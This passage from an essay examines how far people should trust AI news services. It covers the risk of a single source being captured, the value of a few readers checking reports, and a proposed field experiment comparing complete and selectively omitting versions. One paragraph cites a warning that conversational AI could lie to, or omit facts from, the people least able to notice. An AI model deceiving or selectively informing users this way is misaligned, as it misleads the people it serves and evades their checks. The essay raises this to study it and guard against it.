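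Relying on one source also makes capture more dangerous. Suppose each news source has a 5 per cent chance of being under hidden control. The average reader then has a 5 per cent chance of using a captured source, whether the public relies on one source or splits evenly among ten. But if there is only one source, its capture misleads everyone at once and leaves no rival to expose it the way West German news exposed East German television. A single source that everyone trusted would also be more worth capturing, so its chance of capture would probably exceed 5 per cent.

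Distrust can be useful even if only a few readers are distrustful. Suppose 100,000 people read a report, one in a thousand checks it, and each checker has an independent 5 per cent chance of spotting an important omission. The chance that all 100 checkers miss it is about 0.6 per cent. The users who read Grok's prompt did this kind of checking for everyone else.

This protection weakens when each reader gets a different answer. Evans and colleagues warn that conversational AI could lie to the people who know least about a subject while telling the truth to those who would notice. It could omit facts in the same way. An AI news source would therefore be easier to trust if it published the same report to everyone, or at least kept a public record of its answers.

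The risk that a good source will be captured is a reason to keep checking it and reading others, but not to reject everything it reports.

### A field experiment

Researchers could test the hopeful argument by running an AI news service for six months. Participants would receive one of two versions, both containing only true statements. The complete version would include the facts that a politically mixed panel of auditors thought would change readers' conclusions. The selective version would omit some of these facts when they hurt one side. Participants would agree in advance to the possibility of receiving an incomplete version. The researchers would avoid subjects such as health and elections, and would supply the missing facts at the end.

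A third of the people receiving each version would see no information about its record. Another third would see how many of its statements checkers had found to be true, and the rest would see both that number and the auditors' count of important omissions. The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of the six groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise in trust from 20 to 25 per cent. They should recruit enough people who distrust institutions, and enough from each party, to report their results separately.

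Halfway through the study, a technology company would take over the service from a university for half of each group, and the researchers would announce this. The reports would stay the same, so any change in trust compared with the other half would come from people's opinion of the operator.

Researchers would mainly ask participants how many of the next 20 reports they expected to omit an important fact. Researchers could then compare the answers with the auditors' count to see whether trust was warranted. They would also ask whether participants believed the service without checking, and record how often participants opened its sources.

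| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Trust rises only for the complete version, when people see the count of omissions | People give credit for completeness when they can observe it |
| Trust rises equally for both versions when people see only the accuracy figures | People mistake accuracy for completeness |
| Trust stays low for the complete version even when people see its full record | People don't credit the record, or suspicion cancels it out |
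| Trust rises, then falls when the company takes over | Suspicion of the operator outweighs some of the credit |

In the final month, the researchers could switch some readers of the complete version to the selective one without telling them when. If the readers who trusted the service most were the least likely to notice, that would be evidence that readers should keep some distrust even of a source that has earned its reputation.
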